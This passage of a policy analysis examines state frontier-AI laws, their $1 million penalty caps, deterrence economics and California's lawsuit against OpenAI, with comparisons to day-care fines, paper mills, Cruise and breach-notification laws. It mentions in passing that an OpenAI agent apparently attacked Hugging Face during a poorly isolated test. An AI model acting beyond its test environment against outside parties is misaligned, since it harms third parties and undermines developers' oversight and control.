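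California courts have upheld penalties on this scale. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false advertising law. The trial judge had counted violations largely by how widely the company circulated its marketing materials, and set the penalty at $1,250 per violation. But the appeals court struck out another $42 million or so for conversations with doctors, because the state hadn't shown what the sales staff said in them. California would likewise need evidence of who saw OpenAI's statements. Few ChatGPT customers read the technical documents in which a company usually describes its test environment, so a realistic count of violations might be much closer to 80 than to 100,000. A judge must also consider how serious and deliberate the violations were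 and how much the defendant owns, and can set the penalty per violation well below the maximum.

Surrendering profits could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. State law has let the Attorney General seek this remedy in unfair competition cases since 2024. OpenAI earned nothing from the attack itself, but the state might argue that careless testing let the company finish its models sooner and more cheaply, and that it should give up some of what those models earned. If a court agreed, the remedy would target what a company gains by skipping a precaution. The state would still have to work out how much of a general-purpose model's revenue came from careless testing, and the courts have little experience with that calculation.

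A court order may matter most, because it can change what the company does. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests from the internet, for example, or let outsiders inspect its monitoring. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can cost up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. A judge can also hold the company in contempt. By contrast, a developer that paid a penalty under SB 53 could then rewrite its framework and carry on with the same tests.

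Nuisance suits can also produce large payments. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California case over lead paint in homes. Unlike lead paint, which stays on the wall until someone removes it, the Hugging Face attack is over. The state therefore argues that the danger continues as long as OpenAI tests powerful models without enough control. Its announcement of the suit, the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says the public is bearing the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI has since tightened its safeguards and is likely to argue that no nuisance remains.

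The lead paint case also took 19 years from filing to settlement. A payment that far away would deter few companies from releasing a model next month, especially if they expect the technology and the law to have changed completely by then.

### Whether SB 53 plays any part

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. When Bonta's office sued 23andMe, it listed the state's genetic and consumer privacy statutes in the caption alongside the Unfair Competition Law. The omission of SB 53 therefore suggests that the state isn't seeking that law's own penalty from OpenAI, and the remedies Xinhua lists don't include that penalty either.

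California could still use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under its Unfair Competition Law. The "unlawful" branch of that law lets the state treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition, and the state need not name that other law in the caption. The Institute for Law & AI expects California to enforce another AI statute, AB 2013, this way. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about their training data but has no enforcement provision of its own.

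California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. If those policies include the company's frontier AI framework, breaking them would violate SB 53, and the state could use that violation to support an "unlawful" claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint's opening paragraphs don't make this connection. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) describes the Unfair Competition Law claim without mentioning SB 53, and the accounts by Boone, Johnson, Barmann and Xinhua don't mention SB 53 either.

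Bonta hasn't publicly explained his choice of laws, but some reasons seem likely. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, and OpenAI could argue that a promise to keep tests isolated is about ordinary security. SB 53 also exempts honest and reasonable mistakes. No court has yet interpreted it, while courts have been interpreting the Unfair Competition Law for decades. SB 53's enforcement section also provides only for a fine, so it would be little help to a prosecutor who wants a court to change how OpenAI runs its tests.

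Bonta may have been used to the older law. In November 2025 he joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general who asked Congress not to displace state AI laws. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), the coalition wanted states to be able to use existing laws and develop new ones.

SB 53 makes the Attorney General its only enforcer, but a district attorney could try to use the "unlawful" branch to sue over a breach as unfair competition and seek the older law's penalties. A developer would reply that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the Attorney General. No court appears to have decided the point. If the district attorney won, a developer could be sued even when the Attorney General chose not to act.

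### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California also has leverage over OpenAI that it lacks over the company's main competitors, because OpenAI began as a charity and the state Attorney General supervises how charities use their assets. To restructure its business in 2025, OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. *Too Much Chatter?*, by Singer, Stempson and colleagues, describes how the two attorneys general pressed the company on child safety while they reviewed its plan.

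Bonta cleared the restructuring that October after signing a binding agreement with OpenAI. Shopifreaks reports that the agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security and can stop a release.

An agreement like this can be easier to enforce than a statute. If OpenAI denied the committee information or ignored its decision, the state could allege a breach of the agreement without proving a catastrophic risk or a misleading statement. Bonta could also threaten to reopen a restructuring that OpenAI's investors depend on, which would probably worry the company far more than a $1 million fine. How far he could carry out that threat is uncertain, since a court might be reluctant to undo a transaction the state had approved a year earlier.

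The agreement had not prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test, before the committee would normally use its power to stop a release. The complaint's caption cites no charity law, and Bonta doesn't appear to have publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the agreement. His influence also comes from OpenAI's history as a charity. Google and Meta were never charities, so he has no similar agreement to enforce against them.

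### What the suit means for safety promises

People who think safety promises are enforceable can cite this case. Within four months of the attack becoming public, an attorney general sued one of the world's most valuable companies over what it had said about its safety practices. His theory of deception doesn't depend on which document contains a promise. If the state can sue over any misleading public statement, a company gains less by keeping its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy outside its legal framework.

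The case is less encouraging for SB 53 itself. According to state officials, the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Bonta learned about it because the victim detected it. Fifteen attorneys general whose states have no frontier AI law demanded answers from the company before California announced its formal investigation. When California sued, it named two older laws in the caption. It could probably have brought much the same case without SB 53.

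The evidence so far favours this second view, but it consists of only one lawsuit. Bonta may yet add a claim under SB 53, or use the law in a case that fits it better. The lawsuit also does not yet prove that promises are enforceable. OpenAI could win, or it could settle without admitting anything, which might leave the meaning of its promises undecided.

Another developer that secretly shortens its tests might conclude from Bonta's suit that he is willing to sue, but the suit gives it little reason to think he would discover the violation.

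SB 53 may still help prosecutors who sue under the older Unfair Competition Law. That law doesn't generally require a company to say anything about safety, so a company that fears a deception suit can protect itself by saying less. SB 53 requires such statements, which gives prosecutors dated claims to compare with what the company did. How much this helps depends on whether the claims are specific enough for a court to find them false.

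## Comparing the fine with the gain from breaking the rule

If an attorney general sues under one of the three frontier AI laws and wins, the developer would pay at most $1 million per violation in California. It would pay at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York and Illinois. A developer tempted to cut its tests from three weeks to four days can compare these penalties with what it would earn by releasing its model early.

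### How the caps fell

Legislators in California and New York first proposed much higher penalties. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for repeat offences, if the model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first offence would have started at about $10 million.

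In July 2025 Senator Wiener agreed to give SB 53 three tiers of penalty, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The lowest tier covered unknowing violations that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late, and gave the developer 30 days to fix the problem before any penalty. The highest covered knowing violations that created a danger of death, serious injury or catastrophe. By 5 September the bill no longer had tiers, and its maximum penalty had dropped from $10 million to $1 million. The final text only requires the court to base the amount on the violation's severity. The cut therefore most affected knowing and dangerous violations, which are the most important to deter.

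Legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), still called the reduced maximum of $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They had a point, because the abandoned penalty tiers had given late paperwork a grace period and the new text did not. But a court has to consider severity, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum for a clerical error.

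It isn't clear who proposed the $1 million figure. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the late amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but Wiener's staff would not say who had asked for particular edits. Anthropic, which supported the bill, gave technical help and spent $200,000 on lobbying over it, according to a follow-up by the San Francisco Public Press (2026).

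New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which CCIA described as "significantly heavier" than California's. The journalist David Dayen reported that Governor Hochul sent back a complete rewrite in December, based on SB 53 and with a flat maximum of $1 million. Negotiations then raised the maximum for later violations to $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the same figures. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the 72-hour reporting deadline and the new state office among the things legislators won back.

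The governor's official reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). That could justify clearer duties, but it doesn't explain smaller fines. The smaller fines more likely came with the California text. The industry association Tech:NYC had asked for a law closer to California's, and Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Supporters of the bill had also raised nearly $250,000 for her, so donations alone don't explain the outcome. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill, said that legislators "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

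Illinois then adopted New York's final figures, in a bill that the Daily Herald described as mirroring the California and New York laws.

### The caps in minutes of revenue

The table compares the caps with each company's revenue in 2025, the last full year. The figures for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta come from their annual results, and OpenAI's comes from press reports. Anthropic's is an estimate that The Information published in January 2026, before the company filed in October to go public, so the audited figure may differ. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of two, $1 million is between one and four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

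| Company | 2025 revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | $1 million in minutes of revenue | $3 million in minutes of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $403 billion | 0.00025% | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Meta | $201 billion | 0.0005% | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| OpenAI | About $13.1 billion | 0.008% | 40 | 120 |
| Anthropic | About $4.5 billion | 0.02% | 117 | 350 |
| A company at the laws' threshold | $500 million | 0.2% | 1,051 | 3,154 |

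The last row shows the heaviest burden that a single $1 million fine can impose, because smaller developers don't face the penalty. The comparison is a little unfair for Alphabet and Meta, since most of their revenue comes from advertising rather than from selling access to AI models.

However, Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), written by lawyers, calls the $1 million cap "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance. The cap is high by the standards of state consumer law, at 400 times the $2,500 maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies are so "transactional" that even a low fine sends a message.

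The same article divides $1 million by 50 casualties to get $20,000 per life. That figure is misleading because a company can owe SB 53's penalty even when nobody is hurt, and victims of a catastrophe could still sue under other laws.

Comparing a fine with a company's revenue also doesn't show whether the fine deters violations. A $1 million fine is tiny for Alphabet, but it would still be a good reason to follow a rule if breaking it saved only $10,000.

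### When breaking the rule pays

The economist Gary Becker proposed a better test in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. He treated offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. For a company that cares only about money, a simple version of his condition is that breaking the rule pays if

G > p(nF + L)

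Here G is the company's gain, p the chance that the state penalises it, n the number of violations the court finds, F the fine for each, and L all the company's other losses from the case. This is a shorter form of the earlier expected-cost formula. The single p combines the four separate chances, and nF + L replaces the total cost, C. (L stood for the chance that the law survives in that formula, but here it stands for losses.)

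Suppose the developer with the three-week testing promise skips most of its tests. These assumptions are invented, apart from the size of the company, which is close to the annual rate of revenue that Anthropic announced in April 2026:

- The company has revenue of $30 billion a year.
- It releases its model two weeks early and earns 2% more during those two weeks than it otherwise would have.
- All the extra revenue is profit.
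- The state has a 25% chance of penalising it, and the court imposes the maximum for every violation.
- It has no other losses, so L is zero.

Two weeks of revenue is about $1.15 billion, and the gain G is 2% of that, or about $23 million. With p at 25%, the total penalty has to reach four times G, about $92 million, before breaking the promise stops being profitable. California would need to prove 93 violations. New York or Illinois would need to prove 32, because one violation at $1 million and 31 at $3 million come to $94 million.

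Under the old caps, far fewer violations would have been enough. In California, it would have taken ten violations at $10 million each. In New York, it would have taken only four, at $10 million for the first and $30 million for each later one.

The next table keeps the gain at $23 million and varies the chance of a penalty. The 8% in the last row is the combined chance from the first worked example, which used invented figures for detection, enforcement and the law's survival. The right-hand column shows how large the company's other losses would have to be to offset the gain if the court found a single violation.

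| Chance of a penalty | Violations needed in California | Violations needed in New York or Illinois | Other losses needed if there is one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24 | 9 | $22 million |
| 50% | 47 | 17 | $45 million |
| 25% | 93 | 32 | $91 million |
| 8% | 289 | 97 | $287 million |

Even a certain fine wouldn't be enough to deter this company if the court found only one violation. If breaking the rule gave it a lead that raised its earnings by 2%, it would make an extra $1 million, the maximum fine, in about 15 hours. Any longer lead would more than cover the fine.

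The size of the gain is the weakest assumption. Running a model costs money, and if only half of the extra revenue were profit, California would need 47 violations instead of 93. But if customers who came for the early release stayed, and the extra 2% lasted three months, G would be $150 million and California would need 600 violations. A company might also gain nothing, if customers only bought in March what they would have bought in April.

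The fine is a stronger deterrent for smaller companies and for duties that cost little to meet. A developer with $500 million in revenue would gain only about $385,000 from the same two-week lead, so the fines for two violations would be enough to deter it in any of the three states. Suppose a large developer could save $200,000 of staff time by not writing a transparency report. Anyone can see that a report is missing, so a penalty should be fairly likely. At a 25% chance, the expected fine of $250,000 already exceeds the saving. The caps therefore give companies a reasonable incentive to publish their documents on time, but a much weaker one to delay a valuable release when their commitments in those documents require it.

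### Counting violations

The result depends heavily on n, and none of the three laws defines what counts as one violation. The section of SB 53 on Public.Law sets the maximum "per violation" without mentioning days, models or documents. If the developer broke its testing promise, a court could count in several ways:

| Way of counting | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
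|---|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each failure or document: the broken framework, an inaccurate transparency report and a false public statement | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each model, if the company shortened its tests for five models | 5 | $5 million | $13 million |
| Each of the 17 days of testing it skipped | 17 | $17 million | $49 million |
| Each day the model is on sale without the promised tests, for 100 days | 100 | $100 million | $298 million |

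Only the last of these reaches the $92 million needed to deter the company in the example.

SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to publish "a compliant document" or fails to report "an incident", so it would be natural to count one violation per document or incident. The wording is less clear about how to count violations when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A company could argue that this is a single violation, however many of the framework's promises it broke. An attorney general would answer that each broken promise is a separate violation, or that each release made under the shortened tests is.

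Counting by the day looks harder to defend, at least in New York and Illinois. Both laws set a separate penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file its registration, according to Morrison Foerster and the Illinois General Assembly's text. A developer would argue that because legislators wrote a daily penalty for failing to register but not for ignoring a framework, they didn't intend ignoring a framework to be penalized by the day. California's law has no registration penalty, so the question is more open there.

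The New York and Illinois laws are also unclear about when the $3 million maximum begins to apply. In Illinois it covers "a subsequent violation", which could mean the second violation in the same lawsuit (the reading used in the calculations here) or a violation that a company commits after a court has already penalised it once. On the second reading, every violation in a first lawsuit would probably have a $1 million maximum, and New York and Illinois would need 93 violations in the example, as California does.

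All three states could sue over the same conduct, which would raise the total fine. If each proved the same number of violations and the $3 million maximum applied from the second one, 14 violations in each state would be enough to offset the gain. But all three states would have to win, and Illinois can't penalise a developer for breaking its framework until 2028.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a false statement reached. If they did the same here, at $1 million per violation, a misleading safety report with 100,000 readers would carry a maximum penalty of $100 billion. No court is likely to allow that. In a 2005 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, California's Supreme Court held that judges deciding whether a fine is unconstitutionally excessive should consider the defendant's culpability, the harm, the penalties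 in similar laws and the defendant's ability to pay.

No court has yet ruled on how to count violations under any of these laws. A cautious company might prepare for a high count, but one willing to take risks can reasonably expect only a few.

### Losses beyond the fine

The example set L, the losses other than the fine, at zero, which is unrealistic. A company that an attorney general catches breaking a safety promise may lose far more than the fine. With a 25% chance of a penalty and one violation, L only has to exceed $91 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. For a company worth $850 billion, as OpenAI reportedly is, that is about 0.01% of its value.

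A court order could easily cost a company as much as it gained by breaking the rule. In the example, the company gains $23 million from releasing two weeks early. If a judge later delayed another release by eight weeks, and each week of delay cost as much as each week of lead had earned, the company would lose $92 million. A 25% chance of that loss is an expected loss of $23 million, which cancels the gain. The state would have to seek such an order under an older law.

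A lawsuit also exposes internal messages and test records. These can embarrass the company, help other states and private plaintiffs build cases against it, and show competitors how the company works. The company has to pay its lawyers even if it wins, and in a complex case their fees could exceed $1 million long before trial.

Investor lawsuits offer some of the best evidence of how large these losses can be. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders, who said the company had hidden a software flaw that exposed the personal data of users of its Google+ social network. Even a 7% chance of a settlement that size would outweigh the gain in the example. The risk grows when a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic filed to do in October 2026. Under federal securities law, a company is generally liable for important false statements in its offering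 documents even if it made them honestly, whereas SB 53 excuses statements that were honest and reasonable. But the amount investors can recover depends largely on how far the share price fell, so they will have little to sue over if they don't mind that a company shortened its tests.

Breaking a safety promise could also drive away leading researchers, and losing a few of them could cost a company more than any likely penalty. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were, but even a tenth of that sum is ten times California's maximum fine.

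Some customers will also leave quickly over a company's conduct. In February 2026, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day after OpenAI agreed to supply the US military, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. The agreement followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The figure doesn't measure how much revenue OpenAI lost, and a dispute about military use attracts far more attention than a missing safety test.

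Other evidence suggests the losses may be small. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, had helped lead its work on controlling future AI systems and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Investors valued the company at about $86 billion early that year and at $157 billion in October. The departures may still have hurt OpenAI, but not enough to deter investors.

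Studies of share prices help explain why some companies lose much more than others. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 American companies that regulators had accused of misstating their accounts. It estimated that damage to their reputations cost them over 7.5 times as much as all their legal penalties combined. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that had broken environmental rules lost about as much share value as they paid in legal penalties, with little sign of further loss from damaged reputations.

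False accounts harm investors, who can take their money elsewhere, while pollution mostly harms people who do no business with the company. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found the same pattern in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), a study of penalties in Britain. Damage to reputation was nearly nine times the size of the fines when a firm had wronged its customers or investors, but negligible when it had wronged others.

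A broken AI safety promise could harm a developer's customers or other people. If poor testing leaves a model insecure and it leaks business customers' data, those customers have a strong reason to leave. But if poor testing leaves a model that will help someone make a biological weapon, the people in danger are mostly not customers, and the model may be just as useful to those who pay for it. SB 53 is aimed more at this second kind of harm, for which a developer would probably lose less business.

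Some of these losses don't depend on the state. Employees who find out about the shortened tests may resign whether or not anyone sues, and they might have done so before SB 53 existed. Losses count as effects of the law only to the extent that it makes them larger or more likely. The law probably does this somewhat, because it requires a company to publish the promise that employees, customers and investors can later accuse it of breaking.

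Markets can also push a company to release early. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day after its new chatbot, Bard, made a factual error in an advertisement. The drop partly reflected investors' fear that Google was falling behind Microsoft in AI. An executive might conclude from this that accuracy matters, but also that investors would punish a company more severely for being late than a state would for skipping a test.

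## What small fines and reporting duties have done in other industries

The calculations in the previous section assume that a company decides whether to comply by comparing the fine with what it would gain by breaking the law. SB 53's first eleven months don't show whether AI developers do this, because no court has yet imposed the law's penalty. Regulators in other fields have used small fines and reporting duties for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. None of these fields closely resembles frontier AI, so the results may apply to it only in part.

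### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence against small fines comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. The other four had no fine. The six centres dropped the fine without explanation at the start of week 17.

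The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from their data.

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that charged the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and couldn't rule out either. One is that the fine gave parents information. The parents' contract didn't cover lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling the child. Once the fine was introduced, parents could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Removing it later gave them no reason to think the centre had become stricter, which would explain why late pick-ups stayed high.

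The other explanation is that the fine changed how parents saw the teacher's extra time, from a favour they shouldn't abuse to a service they could buy. The price was reasonable, since a babysitter at the time charged about as much for half an hour.

Later studies disagree. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres, this time following individual families, and late pick-ups rose again. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before the fine. But when other researchers described a similar day-care scenario in an online survey, respondents said a fine would make them less likely to be late, and they went back to their earlier answers once the fine ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the conflict suggests that the effect depends on the setting. Gneezy and Rustichini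 accepted that a large enough fine would deter.

The information-based explanation is more worrying for AI. Before SB 53, a developer that broke its voluntary safety policy couldn't be sure whether the result would be nothing, a lawsuit or a much stricter law. SB 53 put a figure of $1 million on the violation, and a developer that took this as the most it could lose might become less careful. But the older laws still apply. Unlike the Haifa parents, developers also have a reminder, in California's suit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, that the state can ask for more than SB 53's fine.

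It is harder to say whether a fine would weaken a company's sense of obligation. A company doesn't feel guilt as a parent might for keeping a teacher late, but its employees may feel strongly about a safety test. If managers start to treat the fine as one more launch cost, an engineer who objects on principle may find it harder to win the argument. Nobody appears to have measured this inside an AI company.

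### Fines on paper mills

American paper mills responded to small fines very differently. Each mill's permit limits how much pollution it may discharge into a river or lake, and large mills must report their discharges to the regulator every month. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large mills using records from 1988 to 1996. The records contain 423 violations of the limits for two common pollutants, but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

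In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Shimshack and Ward concluded that most of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, because managers who saw another mill fined decided that the regulator was serious.

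The money alone can hardly explain this. There were 24 fines for 423 violations, so the chance of a fine was about 6% and the expected fine for a violation was roughly $2,700. (This is approximate, since one fine can cover several violations.) Managers probably feared heavier penalties later, since federal law allowed up to $25,000 a day for each violation and a regulator that had fined one mill might fine the next one more heavily. The size of a fine mattered much less than whether there was one. A fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about 1% more, while formal warnings and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

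Fines had opposite effects on the parents and the mill managers because the parents learned that the punishment was mild, while the managers learned that it was more likely than they had thought.

Eight of the 23 regulators in the study issued all 24 fines, so a few episodes account for much of the result. Unlike the researchers in Haifa, the regulators also didn't impose fines at random. But an unadjusted comparison of years after a fine with other years showed a similar drop of 62%. In later work, Shimshack and Ward found that enforcement also led mills to cut pollution further below the legal limit. Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack's 2011 review of environmental enforcement research concluded that inspections and penalties reduce violations, including at plants that regulators haven't targeted. Shimshack worked on all three papers, so they aren't fully independent, although the review covers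 many other researchers' studies.

The fines depended on regular reporting and inspections. Regulators could compare each mill's monthly reports with its limit, so an honest report revealed any violation. Inspectors visited each mill about once a year on average, and their longest inspections took about 30 days and included their own water samples. An employee who deliberately falsified a report could go to prison.

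Shimshack and Ward tested whether mills underreported their emissions by checking whether reported emissions were higher in months when an inspector was present. They found no significant difference, but acknowledged that the test would miss a mill that cleaned up its discharges for the visit. An extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did. However, every mill in the study already expected inspections, so this doesn't mean regulators could have managed without them.

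Frontier developers also report on themselves, but there is no official limit to compare their risk summaries with, and SB 53 does not provide for inspectors to check them. The law's penalty for a false statement falls on the company rather than on the employee who wrote it. A mill that exceeds its limit for a month saves on treatment or produces somewhat more paper, while the developer in the earlier example gained $23 million from an early release.

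The effect on other companies is more likely to carry over to frontier AI. There are only a few large frontier developers, and their lawyers follow one another's cases closely, so the first penalty under SB 53 could change behaviour across the industry even if it cost the defendant almost nothing. It would do the most good if the company had hidden the violation for a while, because other developers would then reconsider their own chances of being caught.

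### Cruise's incomplete crash reports

The closest parallel to AI incident reporting is the case of Cruise, a self-driving car company that General Motors (GM) controlled. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

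The next day, Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention that the car had moved again. Cruise gave the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, but left the dragging out of the required one-day and ten-day written reports. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

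The authorities responded at very different speeds:

| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of Cruise's permits for driverless cars, with no end date |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 fine |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty, with regular reports and meetings for at least two years |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred for three years |

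The California Public Utilities Commission's fine was the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information (Kachwala and Shepardson, 2024). Cruise first offered $75,000, then raised its offer to the full amount after the commission asked in a ruling why it shouldn't pay more. The criminal fine was for giving NHTSA a false record to influence its investigation, which Cruise admitted (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

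The three fines come to about $2.1 million. Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive, so the fines equalled less than seven hours of its losses. CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* reports an earlier forecast that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030. At that rate, the company would have earned enough to cover the fines in about 22 minutes.

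The suspension led Cruise to take its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days, although California had no power over them outside the state. GM then replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's almost 4,000 employees (Fortune, 2024). All of this happened before Cruise paid any of the fines.

GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Its executives had insisted for more than a year that the cars would return (Mathews, 2024). The suspension clearly caused the 2023 shutdown. It probably also contributed to GM's exit, because Cruise lost a year while competitors kept carrying passengers. But GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and other carmakers had abandoned self-driving projects because of the cost, without any scandal.

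It also isn't clear how much of the suspension was punishment for the incomplete account. The DMV found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that its cars were unsafe. It could have suspended the permits because the cars were unsafe, even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day. The case is therefore better evidence that losing a permit matters to a company than that a company will lose its permit for hiding an incident.

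The fines did some good. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. NHTSA's order also required new reports every 90 days on Cruise's software, its traffic violations and its benchmarks for judging its own safety. Regulators might have learned a great deal from these reports, but GM closed the service less than three months after the order took effect.

Regulators discovered the omission because they had two versions of the same event. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency, which a spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) was NHTSA. The crash also happened on a public street and seriously injured someone, so investigators would have looked at it closely anyway. An AI developer's internal test normally leaves no such evidence outside the company. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York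 and Illinois. Officials could notice differences between the three accounts, but only if they were willing and legally able to share confidential reports.

NHTSA also had a clearer rule to enforce than the one in SB 53. Its form requires a description of what happened before, during and after the crash, so a report that stopped at the first impact was plainly incomplete. SB 53 requires only a short and plain statement, so a developer that left out an embarrassing detail would have more room to argue that it had complied. The federal statute also counts each day of a violation separately, which helps explain how one crash could lead to a $1.5 million penalty.

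Cruise wasn't open with its regulators, even though it dealt with them constantly. According to Fortune, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the company's executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators. GM blamed poor leadership.

### Letters about stolen data

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data has been stolen or exposed. Like SB 53, these laws rely heavily on disclosure. According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), they should work mainly by leading companies to invest in security beforehand, because a company that has to admit a breach may lose its reputation and customers. The paper also says it is far from settled whether this happens.

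*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared reports of identity theft across states that adopted disclosure laws at different times. It estimated that a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Since breaches caused at most about 35% of known identity thefts, the total would have fallen by at most about 2%. Some of the reduction may also have come from people protecting themselves after a warning, rather than from better security.

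Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no systematic evidence that the laws had reduced breaches and no sign that they had created a market in which companies compete on privacy. Another analysis, which followed individual companies, found a significant fall in breaches, especially at those that relied most on sensitive customer data.

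Part of the disagreement may come from a measurement problem. *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could* (Vaaler, 2023) cites the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which collects breaches that have become public, as the source of its breach counts. A disclosure law makes more breaches public, so the count could stay the same or rise even if security improved. California's reports of AI incidents will have the same problem. A higher total in 2028 could mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies are reporting more honestly.

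The average can also hide differences between laws. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari that groups the laws by whether companies must also notify regulators and by who can enforce them. A law that only requires companies to notify consumers may do little, because a person who receives a notice can't easily tell whether another company would be safer.

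Officials may understand AI incident reports, but customers never see them. A confidential report can't damage a company's reputation unless an official acts on it or someone leaks it, and experience with the breach laws suggests that even public disclosure has a modest effect on companies.

### The $5 billion Facebook order

The threat of a much larger fine doesn't guarantee compliance either. In 2012 Facebook settled Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accusations that it had misled users about their privacy. The company paid nothing, but the FTC could seek penalties if Facebook broke the terms. In July 2019, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users, the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for breaking them.

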